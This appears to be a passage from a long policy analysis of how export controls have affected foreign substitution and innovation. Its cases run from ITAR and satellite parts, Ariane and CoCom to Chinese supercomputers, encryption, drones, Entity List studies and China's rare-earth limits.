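His last objection is that Europe and China would have expanded anyway. He cites their navigation satellites as evidence, including two Galileo test satellites that he says Europe launched in 2002. The first Galileo test satellite flew in December 2005, and a government navigation system is weak evidence about commercial sales in any case. A better argument is that European companies already had 9 percent of the communications satellite market in 1994–98, so they did not need ITAR to enter it. Their governments also invested directly in commercial satellite designs. European manufacturers introduced three new standard satellite models in the five years before the Air Force study, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999.

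Hoffner asks why, if ITAR spurred European investment, Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when ITAR also applied. One answer is that ITAR was less of a burden then, because a European company with American parts in its satellite did not face a blanket refusal whenever a customer wanted a cheap Chinese launch. But this explains a few sales better than it explains Europe's rise to 23 percent of communications satellites in 2002–06.

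### How much of the fall the rules could explain

World revenue averaged about $10.2 billion a year in 2002–06. If American companies had kept their 63 percent share, they would have taken about $6.4 billion a year, roughly $2.2 billion more than the $4.2 billion they actually took.

The companies estimated that they lost $588 million a year in sales. That figure covers every kind of space product and service, but even if all of it had been satellites, it would account for only about a quarter of the gap. The trade association's figure of $21 billion works out to about $1.9 billion a year. That is close to what the loss would be if the rules had caused the entire fall in market share, which no other evidence supports.

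Economists and engineers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, reached a similar view at the time. In *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008) found no "compelling case" that American controls explained the lost share. They thought growing foreign competence and the industry's normal ups and downs explained it better, and they found little quantitative evidence that the rules had hurt the main satellite builders abroad.

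They cautioned that licensing delays had become serious only recently, so the harm might not yet have appeared in the sales figures. They also warned that a technological lead can erode unnoticed, and that by the time the loss shows up in the data, it may be too late to reverse. The later recovery suggests that the companies that build whole satellites avoided a permanent loss, but their total revenue would not necessarily show harm to their suppliers.

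### The parts makers

Small suppliers had a harder time with the rules because a company needs much the same lawyers, training and paperwork for a $50,000 valve as for a far larger order. In the Air Force study, compliance cost the main contractors about 1 percent of their foreign sales, and the lowest tier of suppliers between 6 and 8 percent. Chao told Congress that the people who drafted the law had never intended it to cover every component, down to "a simple bolt".

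Subcontractors were also the most likely to say that ITAR-free products had affected them, with about 44 percent saying so, compared with 31 percent of the main contractors. That makes sense, because European manufacturers build their own satellites and, to escape ITAR, have to stop buying American parts such as valves and chips.

By 2009 there were plenty of alternatives to American satellite parts. Abbey and Lane's *United States Space Policy* lists a satellite motor from EADS and propulsion equipment from Marotta and Surrey Satellite Technology in Britain. Their makers described all of these products as ITAR-free. The Air Force study mentions a star tracker, a camera that works out which way a satellite is pointing. Its makers redesigned it to use French components instead of American ones after the European Space Agency had spent a year studying the effects of ITAR.

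None of this proves that the rules created these products. A British manufacturer of propulsion equipment would advertise a product as ITAR-free even if it had developed it twenty years earlier for another reason. The star tracker is better evidence, because engineers changed an existing design specifically to remove American parts.

American suppliers described the same process in the 2014 survey. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security that European customers, wary of ITAR, would ask a local company to design a similar product. The local company could then sell it worldwide, including in the United States, and spread its costs over more units. A very small American firm was licensing its thruster technology to European and Japanese companies because it found selling abroad difficult. Another firm said such licences kept it in business but would eventually create competitors.

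These losses are the kind most likely to last, because a satellite manufacturer tests a component at length before trusting it in orbit and then uses it on one satellite after another. Once a European replacement has flown successfully, the manufacturer has little reason to repeat that testing to switch back to an American part when Washington relaxes a rule.

The sales figures are more encouraging than the testimony. The lowest tier of suppliers increased their foreign sales, mostly of spacecraft and components, from roughly $80 million in 2003 to $123 million in 2006. Subcontractors' foreign sales roughly doubled to nearly $1 billion, although services made up more than two thirds of that. Most suppliers in both groups were in good financial health. Sales did not collapse, at least in those years, but they might have grown faster under looser rules. The study lacks the comparable figures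 from before 1999 needed to settle the question.

The smallest suppliers also had foreign sales of only around $100 million a year, so they can hardly account for much of the $588 million a year that the industry said it was losing. The worry about them had more to do with security than money. Abbey and Lane cite a 2007 analysis by the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Air Force on space programmes, warning that in some critical areas the United States had only one supplier left, or one that was financially weak. Losing a few European contracts could drive such a company out of the business.

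### After 2014

The return to Commerce removed much of the reason to avoid American parts, at least for satellites that were not going to China. Many components could now go to NATO countries and other close allies without an individual licence. Thirteen of the twenty countries that bought the most from American space exporters qualified for this exemption.

Sixteen technologies that the Pentagon considered critical, including certain antennas and optics, stayed under the State Department's ITAR controls, and the see-through rule still applies to them. The reform gave American companies a better chance with customers they had partly kept, but because China was still closed, they could not win back the customers they had lost completely.

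As one would expect, Thales Alenia Space decided to keep its American suppliers. When licences are easier to get and there are no sales to China to protect, avoiding a good American component would usually cost more than it saved.

European governments have become warier when they buy for their armed forces. In May 2025 the European Union adopted SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which offers member states up to 150 billion euros in loans for defence purchases. Under SAFE, no more than 35 percent of a product's component costs may come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. For more complex equipment, including space systems, the contractor must also have design authority, meaning the freedom to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the scheme and the legal right to replace or remove any part that such a country restricts.

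This demand is milder than the one Alcatel set itself in 2002. A military satellite bought with a SAFE loan can contain an ITAR-controlled American part, as long as the satellite's manufacturer has the right to remove it. But that right is of little use if nobody else makes the part, so manufacturers who want these contracts have a reason to keep track of possible European suppliers even while they buy the American part.

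## What happened when launchers, computers, encryption and drones were restricted?

France had quarrelled with Washington over satellites a generation before the ITAR-free Spacebus. In the late 1960s, France and West Germany were building two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, but Europe had no working rocket that could put them in orbit. The United States had several, but it also had a commercial stake to protect in Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the only global network of commercial satellites. By 1972 the United States was supplying 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat was spending 92 percent of its money there.

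A 1965 presidential directive told American agencies not to help other countries build rival systems. So when the managers of Symphonie asked to buy two launches in 1968, NASA agreed only if the satellites stayed experimental. The managers concluded that NASA would refuse to launch any later satellite that might make money.

### A rocket of Europe's own

Over the next few years European officials tried to find out what the United States would launch, and the answer kept changing. In October 1970 the State Department promised to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean a two-thirds majority against, so they would need just over a third of the votes. Four months later the department said that two-thirds of the members had to vote in favour.

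For the sake of independence, European governments agreed in late 1971 to prefer European rockets if they cost at most 25 percent more than comparable foreign ones. The limit would no longer apply if the United States refused a launch.

At the time, the European governments had no suitable rocket of their own. Their joint project, Europa II, failed on its launch in November 1971, and they cancelled it in April 1973. According to ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, ministers from ten countries approved its replacement, Ariane, on 31 July 1973. Ariane first flew nearly six and a half years later, in December 1979. Its designers had avoided new technology and borrowed from Diamant, an existing French rocket. A founder of Arianespace, the company that sells the launches, recalls in Via Satellite that an order won from Intelsat in 1977 helped make the case for a commercial company. By the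 mid-1990s Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites.

ArianeGroup, which now builds the Ariane rocket, calls the American conditions on the two Symphonie launches the impetus for the programme. André Lebeau, a French space official who later ran CNES, thought Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the launches without conditions. Both had some interest in a story of French defiance, and the record supports only part of that story.

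European governments had been developing a rocket together since 1964, before Symphonie existed. France and Belgium wanted a European launcher throughout. Britain thought it a waste of money, and West Germany lost interest after the failure of 1971. The American conditions gave the French a good argument, but Germany and Britain agreed only as part of a package that also funded Germany's project, a laboratory to fly on the Space Shuttle, and Britain's, a maritime communications satellite.

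The refusal was also only partial. The United States launched both Symphonie satellites, in December 1974 and August 1975, but limited the Europeans to non-commercial use, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The Europeans signed the launch agreement in June 1974, almost a year after approving Ariane, so the earlier uncertainty influenced the decision to build Ariane rather than the final terms.

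Ariane's later success owed a good deal to an unrelated American choice. NASA had planned to move commercial satellites from ordinary rockets to the Shuttle, but the Challenger explosion in 1986 ended that plan. Washington's conditions may have helped to get Ariane built, but they explain little of its success in attracting customers.

### CoCom and the Soviet copies

The Soviet Union faced much broader restrictions. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan kept a common list of goods, including computers, that they would not normally sell to the Soviet bloc. They negotiated the list in a Paris committee known as CoCom, which lasted until 1994.

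In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's System/360, a computer family announced in 1964. The appeal was that the copies would run programs written for IBM's machines. But the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts the historian Chris Miller's finding that Soviet chipmaking had the same problem. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to newer technology.

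The Soviet Union acquired a great deal of Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it, and American and West German firms helped build the country's most advanced chip plant. The Pentagon estimated that these acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to make the theft look effective. Still, its estimate does not fit the view that the copies fell steadily further behind. Perhaps each is true of different products. A design bureau with stolen drawings and a few smuggled machines may be able to make a modern missile chip long before the country's factories can make a decent office computer.

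Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet economy more than the embargo. A factory manager had to meet a production quota, and installing a new process put that at risk. Hardly anything the military learned reached civilian industry, and there was no consumer market to reward a better product.

The embargo can hardly be the whole reason Soviet managers failed with technology they obtained without the supplier's help, because they also seem to have struggled when they had that help. The most telling evidence comes from chemical plants, which Western firms did sell to the Soviet Union. In one case, the plant's managers made the British exporters rewrite the operating instructions to specify how many times to turn a valve, and in which direction. The imports left the industry dependent on more imports.

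There is still a case for CoCom. Its members had most of the world's advanced technology, so a Soviet buyer turned down by an American firm could not just order from a Japanese one. The members also had little to lose, since the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their total trade. CoCom's decisions, made in Paris, applied to every member at once. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno regard as authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics.

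Firms in member countries did break the embargo. Toshiba, a Japanese manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that made quieter submarine propellers, after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. But smugglers could supply single machines more easily than the spare parts, servicing and new models that Western factories routinely got from their suppliers. The embargo probably did the most harm by limiting this continuing supply, which the Soviet economy was poorly equipped to replace.

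Much less of this is true of China. It is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which supply chip technology, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, faces no direct military threat from China. Washington also negotiates with each ally separately, and Chinese firms have stocked up in the months between an American announcement and the allies' own rules.

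Above all, Chinese firms compete in world markets and have shown that they can absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Lind and Mastanduno point to solar panels and to lithium-ion batteries, about 80 percent of which now come from China. They conclude that denying technology to China will be harder than denying it to the Soviet Union was, but concede that the United States and its allies still control most of the advanced technology. Solar panels are also an imperfect guide to chips, because China built that industry with foreign expertise and investment that nobody was trying to withhold.

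### Two Chinese supercomputers

In June 2016 China unveiled the world's fastest computer, the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on a Chinese processor. A year earlier, news had broken that the United States was blocking sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. The dates don't support the impression that the TaihuLight was a quick response to the block.

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese projects, and then refused permission, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). In February 2015 Commerce put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. The university had used American chips to build Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Commerce listed it because it believed that Tianhe-2 and an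 earlier machine served "nuclear explosive activities", according to its notice in the Federal Register (2015).

TaihuLight came from a different organisation, which had been building supercomputers around its own chips for years, including one that had been running since 2011 on an older processor in the same series. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the embargo "probably didn't impact" the timetable, because TaihuLight was already due to receive the new chip. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, report that programmers started work on a pilot system about a year before the launch. That work began some nine months after Commerce first stopped Intel, and designing a new processor takes years. The money came from a state research programme dating from 1986.

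The machine reached 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion calculations a second) on the standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2, and used less electricity. Jack Dongarra, an editor of the world ranking, said in HPCwire's *Jack Dongarra Shares Assessment of World's Newest No. 1 Supercomputer* (2016) that it was bigger than expected, although rumours had circulated for more than a year.

Its weakness was memory. By Fu and colleagues' figures, each processor could do about 180 calculations in the time it took to fetch one new number. A program would therefore leave most of the chip idle unless it reused the same numbers many times. Programmers had to rewrite a good deal of software to get useful work out of it, but two scientific programs sustained 30 to 40 petaflops.

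The refusal is more likely to have affected Tianhe-2. Its builders had planned to upgrade it by the end of 2015 with Intel's next accelerator, a chip that does heavy arithmetic alongside the main processor. In July 2015 its system designer, Yutong Lu, announced that they would use a Chinese accelerator instead. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred that the university must already have been developing the chip, because the university promised delivery within a year.

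The Tianhe-2A upgrade was only about a quarter complete by September 2017, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The finished machine entered the world supercomputer ranking in June 2018, about two and a half years behind the original plan.

The new chip, the Matrix-2000, could do about 2.5 trillion calculations a second (Feldman, 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). It was more than twice as fast as the old Intel accelerator and a little slower than the one China could not buy. The upgraded machine still used Intel's main processors.

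Without the refusal, Intel would probably have won the order and China would have had its upgrade sooner. The refusal gave one Chinese supercomputer chip a customer that had been planning to buy American, though it did not make China start designing such chips. It was less successful at keeping Intel's ordinary processors out of military hands. The same university kept getting Xeon chips, Lind and Mastanduno report, and other listed institutes bought through shell companies or Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

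The United States later restricted the organisations that developed and used the substitute. In April 2021 the Commerce Department put the Shanghai centre that designed the TaihuLight chip on the Entity List, along with Sunway Microelectronics and the Wuxi supercomputing centre that operates the machine (full list in Federal Register, 2021). Designing chips in China did not protect their makers from US controls if they still needed foreign software or a foreign factory.

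### Encryption

Encryption was far easier to replace than a processor, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description of the method. The United States nevertheless treated most encryption software as a munition under ITAR until 1996. American intelligence agencies knew that strong encryption would eventually spread, and the main purpose of the controls was to delay it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

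A company could usually avoid the arms rules if its software used keys of only 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, used in the American government's standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in under four hours with a network of ordinary workstations. Researchers in Switzerland had published an encryption method with 128-bit keys at the start of the decade.

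The Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES freely. According to Tech Monitor's summary, it warned that foreign competitors might otherwise take the business American vendors were leaving open. It also cautioned that ending the controls alone would not guarantee American companies a market abroad.

By 1999, American encryption products had plenty of foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar count in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

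Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count is easy to check because the products are listed by name, but it doesn't show how many copies were sold or why the products existed. Internet use was growing rapidly in those years, and companies everywhere wanted secure email and private networks. Hoffman and colleagues left the causes to future research.

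Brokat, a German company that sold internet banking software, is the clearest example of a control creating a business. German banks could not get strong encryption in the American browsers of the time, and Brokat offered it. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by a federal advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the American rules had cost American firms much more than encryption sales. Brokat went bankrupt in 2001 after the dot-com crash.

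Most ordinary users do not seem to have switched to foreign encryption products. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the rules may have discouraged American companies from putting better security into general-purpose programs. Banks that wanted strong encryption could buy it abroad, but ordinary users relied on whatever came with their browsers. If the controls were meant to delay the everyday use of strong encryption, they probably had some success even as foreign products multiplied, though they were much less effective against anyone with serious secrets to keep.

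In January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions on encryption exports. By the time of the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, only code-breaking tools and products that let customers plug in their own encryption still needed a licence.

The foreign share of encryption products was higher sixteen years after the controls were relaxed than it had been under them, which makes it harder to blame the controls for the foreign industry. In December 1997 the surveys counted 656 foreign products and 963 American ones, making the total 41 percent foreign. Schneier's 2016 *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* counted 546 foreign products out of 865, or 63 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods. Companies that the controls had helped to start might account for some of the later foreign share, but the simpler explanation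 is that the knowledge had spread.

### Armed drones and a Canadian camera

American limits on drone exports grew out of an agreement about missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies founded in 1987, asks its members to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Reaper, the main American armed drone, exceeds that threshold. For years the United States sold armed Reapers only to a few close allies and refused requests from governments in the Middle East.

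China does not belong to the regime, and during the 2010s it sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq, Egypt and other countries. These buyers did not have to develop anything, so they could switch as fast as China could deliver. The Chinese drones were cheaper than the Reaper and generally worse. Iraq had trouble keeping its Chinese drones in the air, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019.

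In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened the American policy by treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as below the threshold. Chinese competition was one of the arguments for the change. It is hard to say how many sales the old policy had lost, because some customers would have bought Chinese drones anyway for their low price.

After failing to get armed drones from the United States, Turkey took the slower route of building its own, the Bayraktar TB2. The drone still depended on a camera turret from Wescam, an American-owned Canadian company, to find targets and guide missiles to them. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the turret because Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled the export permits in April 2021.

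Within about a month of the suspension, the TB2 was making test flights with a turret from the Turkish company Aselsan. Aselsan had been working on that turret for several years, and Turkey had been warned in October 2019, when Canada halted new arms permits after Turkey sent troops into Syria. The Turkish turret was heavier than the Canadian one, which matters on a small aircraft, but it was good enough to use. The suspension forced the TB2's manufacturer to rely on it sooner.

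### What the Soviet Union was missing

Aselsan's turret and the Matrix-2000 both had a head start, and so did Ariane in a looser sense. A head start alone cannot explain the difference, because the Soviet Union also had capable engineers and its own computer designs before it decided to copy IBM.

Ariane had to win orders from satellite operators who could choose other rockets, and Brokat had to satisfy banks. Soviet computer factories had no customers who could take their business elsewhere. They answered to planners, who counted the machines delivered but had little means of judging their quality.

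The Soviet Union also had to replace far more at once. Turkey lost a camera and the builders of Tianhe-2 lost an accelerator, but both could still get most of the other parts they needed from abroad. Soviet engineers who copied a chip still had to find pure chemicals, test equipment and spare parts, much of which was also on CoCom's list. They had also chosen to match IBM's machines, so IBM's decisions determined what they had to build next, whereas the designers of Ariane only needed a simple rocket that could reach the right orbit.

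Because there is only one failure to study, nobody can say exactly how much of it was due to the embargo and how much to the Soviet economy. The evidence from the chemical plants suggests that the economy mattered more. If so, the Soviet case is a poor guide to how the same embargo would affect a country whose firms have to compete.

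## What do statistical studies find about firms that lose access?

Export controls that applied to only some Chinese firms give researchers more evidence than the single Soviet case. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the affected firms changed after a control with how much a similar group of unaffected firms changed over the same period. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the control, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

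The findings conflict. Chinese firms that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 then patented more than similar firms. One detailed study found that firms the United States later put on the Entity List patented less, but other studies found that they patented more.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

In July 2006 BIS proposed requiring licences for some goods that exporters could previously send to China without one. Under the final rule of June 2007, an exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Small exporters in particular struggled to tell which Chinese customers had military ties, and many firms avoided any sale that looked risky.

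The draft rule covered 77 types of product, and the final rule covered 59. Liu and colleagues followed about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013, and compared those that had imported any of the 59 restricted types before 2007 with those that had imported only types among the 18 dropped from the draft. They also studied Chinese suppliers of the restricted types.

| What firms did in a given year | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in the amount |
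|---|---|---|---|
| Imported restricted goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imported restricted goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Spent money on R&D | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Applied for any patent | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Applied for a patent related to the restricted goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| The same, among Chinese suppliers | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

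Most of these firms hardly patented at all, so the large percentages in the last column reflect small increases in the number of applications. The 41 percent rise is roughly ten extra applications a year per hundred firms. Among suppliers, the 361 percent rise is about seven extra applications a year per hundred firms, on a base of about two. The percentages also depend partly on how a researcher treats firms with zero patents, so the changes in shares are more reliable.

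The import figures probably exaggerate the fall. A firm counted as affected if it had bought restricted goods at least once before 2007, while the comparison firms had never bought any. A firm that buys a restricted machine once every ten years would seem to have stopped buying in 2007 even without a rule. The rule clearly had some effect, though, because the restricted products also shrank as a share of everything China bought from the United States, and that share doesn't depend on how firms were classified.

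The size of the fall in imports is uncertain, but it did the firms little visible harm. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their profits showed no clear change. The firms may have bought from Chinese suppliers, redesigned their products or never needed the goods very much, but the data cannot show which.

The extra patenting began soon after the rule and lasted until at least 2013. It extended well beyond the goods firms had lost access to, with patents on other subjects rising by 42 percent. Simple copying is unlikely to explain the increase. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known abroad, yet the number of patents granted in China also rose.

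The evidence on R&D spending is weaker than the evidence on patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a close counterpart, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the increases in patents still were. Using a third method on a smaller sample, they again found a rise in patents related to the restricted goods, but not in total patents.

A more basic worry is that officials did not choose the 18 dropped products at random. They considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The restricted list contained more electrical goods, including semiconductors, while the dropped products were more often machinery and optical or surgical instruments. If Chinese electronics firms were about to start patenting faster than other manufacturers anyway, the comparison would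 overstate the rule's effect. Matching firms partly accounts for differences between industries, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

The supplier result matters most for substitution, because those firms might have made the replacements, but it is also the weakest. Liu and colleagues had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they identified suppliers from that year's tax invoices and traced those firms back through earlier years. Some of the firms may have won their customers because they had already developed the product. R&D spending and total patents did not clearly rise, so the suppliers seem to have redirected existing research towards the restricted goods more than they expanded it.

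### Firms on the Entity List

An Entity Listing names a company instead of a product. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. They compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting records. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9 percent relative to its counterparts, or by 14.0 percent when weighted by citations from later patents.

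Much of the damage seems to have come from losing American collaborators. Between 2002 and 2012, inventors in the United States contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the American, European and international patent systems. Firms that had worked with American inventors did so less after they were listed, and their patenting fell. Firms without such ties patented no less than before, and by one measure they patented more.

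The listings also affected unlisted firms. Other Chinese firms working in the same technologies patented slightly less, but patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply those technologies. The increase fits what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers.

A fall in patents at these firms may overstate the fall in invention. A company under American restrictions has good reason to keep its discoveries secret, or to patent them through an affiliate that the US government has not listed. As Cao and colleagues note, it also has less reason to seek patents in countries where it has lost customers. The data end in 2021, only two or three years after many of the firms were listed.

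*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites four studies that found the opposite, with listed firms doing better on measures including patent filings and R&D intensity. R&D intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise just because sales fall. If a firm keeps spending $10 million on research while its sales drop from $100 million to $42 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10 to 24 percent. This effect on the ratio cannot explain why some studies also counted more patents.

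Those invented sales figures reflect the average drop that Albertson and colleagues found. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and compared the accounts of listed Chinese firms with those of similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

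Restricting what a firm may buy also does a lot of damage to its sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the firm's products get worse without American parts, customers become wary of it, or it cannot make enough to fill its orders. Some of the business may also have moved to unlisted affiliates, which would make the loss look larger than it was, but they cannot detect this with their data.

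The study found no effect on the firms' solvency, but that is weak evidence that listed firms survive. Only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms had published enough accounts to be included. Each needed at least three years of figures after its listing, so a firm that went bankrupt in the second year would not be in the sample.

### American suppliers and their replacements

If listed firms lose American suppliers, other suppliers may gain the business. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a database of which companies supply which to examine both the listed firms and the American suppliers they lost.

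American suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict in the 20 trading days after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, relative to other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Within three years, they had not found new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the loss.

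The revenue figure is more convincing than the share prices. BIS often lists Chinese companies when US-China relations are bad, and investors may then sell the shares of any company with large Chinese sales. Some of the $130 billion may therefore reflect fear of a wider conflict.

The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable firms did, perhaps because they feared further controls or feared that the goods would reach a listed firm. They took on fewer new Chinese customers as well. Crosignani and colleagues put that drop at 60 to 68 percent, but the coefficients in an earlier version of the paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), imply about 40 percent. Even a 40 percent drop means that a listing gives Chinese component makers a chance to sell to many more buyers than just the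 listed firm.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar pattern after Washington restricted certain exports to Russia in 2014. The affected American firms also exported less of their other products, and less to other countries.

The listed Chinese firms found replacements fairly quickly. The earlier version's estimates imply that they formed 49 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than other Chinese firms did. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter, while the total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers outside the United States also earned more after their Chinese customers were added to the list. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which sold more to listed Chinese firms until its own government intervened.

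These figures count relationships and don't measure how much the new suppliers sold or how good their products were. A new Chinese supplier could be a distributor reselling American parts. The American estimates also compare firms within the same industry, but the Chinese estimates do not. Most of the listed firms were in telecommunications, electronics and transport. If Beijing was already pressing companies in those industries to buy Chinese, the estimated effect of the listings would include the effect of that pressure.

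Losing customers could also slow research at the American firms, making it easier for Chinese rivals to catch up, but there is little sign of this so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm.

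### China's rare-earth limits

In 2010 China itself restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, batteries and lasers. It mined about 98 percent of the world's supply. In July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats and Japan detained the captain, reports spread that China had halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal.

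New supplies of rare earths came slowly. A processing plant in Malaysia started up in 2013, and the Mountain Pass mine in California reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. Manufacturers responded faster by looking for ways to use less. A South Korean company, Daesung Electric, filed a patent for a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet, and cited the recent price rise as its reason.

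Economists call this directed technological change, meaning that inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. An input that is hard to replace offers a larger reward for doing this, although the problem is also harder. If the price of a minor input rises r-fold, a manufacturer's spending on it changes by a factor of about r^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is lower for inputs that are harder to replace.

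Suppose a company spends 1 million dollars a year on a metal. An invention that halves the amount it needs would save 500,000 dollars. Then the metal's price rises tenfold. If the metal is easy to replace (σ = 2), the company switches to something else and its spending on the metal falls to 100,000 dollars, so the invention would save only 50,000. If the metal is hard to replace (σ = 0.5), spending rises to about 3.2 million dollars and the invention would save 1.6 million.

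Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, tested this on manufacturing industries in the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They scored each industry's exposure by how much of each rare earth it used and how hard that metal was to replace, then checked whether more exposed industries behaved differently after 2010. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs (σ) is well below 1 in many of these industries, and lower in those that use rare earths more heavily.

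Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above the average produced 7.4 percent more patents for saving or replacing rare earths. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. That adds up to only about 3 percent over nine years, but the increase is surprising because the limits had made these industries' inputs scarcer. The effect on exports was clearest in Europe and Japan. For the United States alone, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

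Makers of storage batteries were the heaviest users of rare earths, and they would probably have sold more batteries after 2010 even without a shortage. But Alfaro and colleagues give two good reasons to think that growing world demand for batteries and electric motors does not explain the gains. The more exposed industries inside China, where rare earths were still plentiful, did not gain in the same way. The surge in patents also died away after 2015, when China lifted its quotas following a World Trade Organization ruling, even though demand for electric cars kept growing.

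The second answer also suggests that this kind of substitution has a limit, because manufacturers lost much of their reason to keep inventing ways around rare earths once they were cheap again. China still controls about 90 percent of rare-earth processing, and it restricted exports again in April 2025. By then, fifteen years after the first shock, foreign manufacturers had learned to use less but still depended on supplies that China could cut off.

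The comparison is between more and less exposed industries, so it doesn't show that the rest of the world gained overall. Alfaro and colleagues estimate the total effect with an economic model, in which invention offsets nearly all of the loss to other countries, but China still gains modestly from the original limits.

### Why patents rose after one control and fell after the other

The Entity List restricts firms more broadly than the 2007 rule did. A firm that lost access to an American component in 2007 could still buy other American goods, work with American inventors and sell abroad without a stigma. It had a specific problem to solve and kept most of its resources. A listed firm needs a licence for practically everything covered by Commerce's rules, and BIS usually presumes it will refuse the application. The firm may then have to lay off the engineers it needs to develop a substitute.

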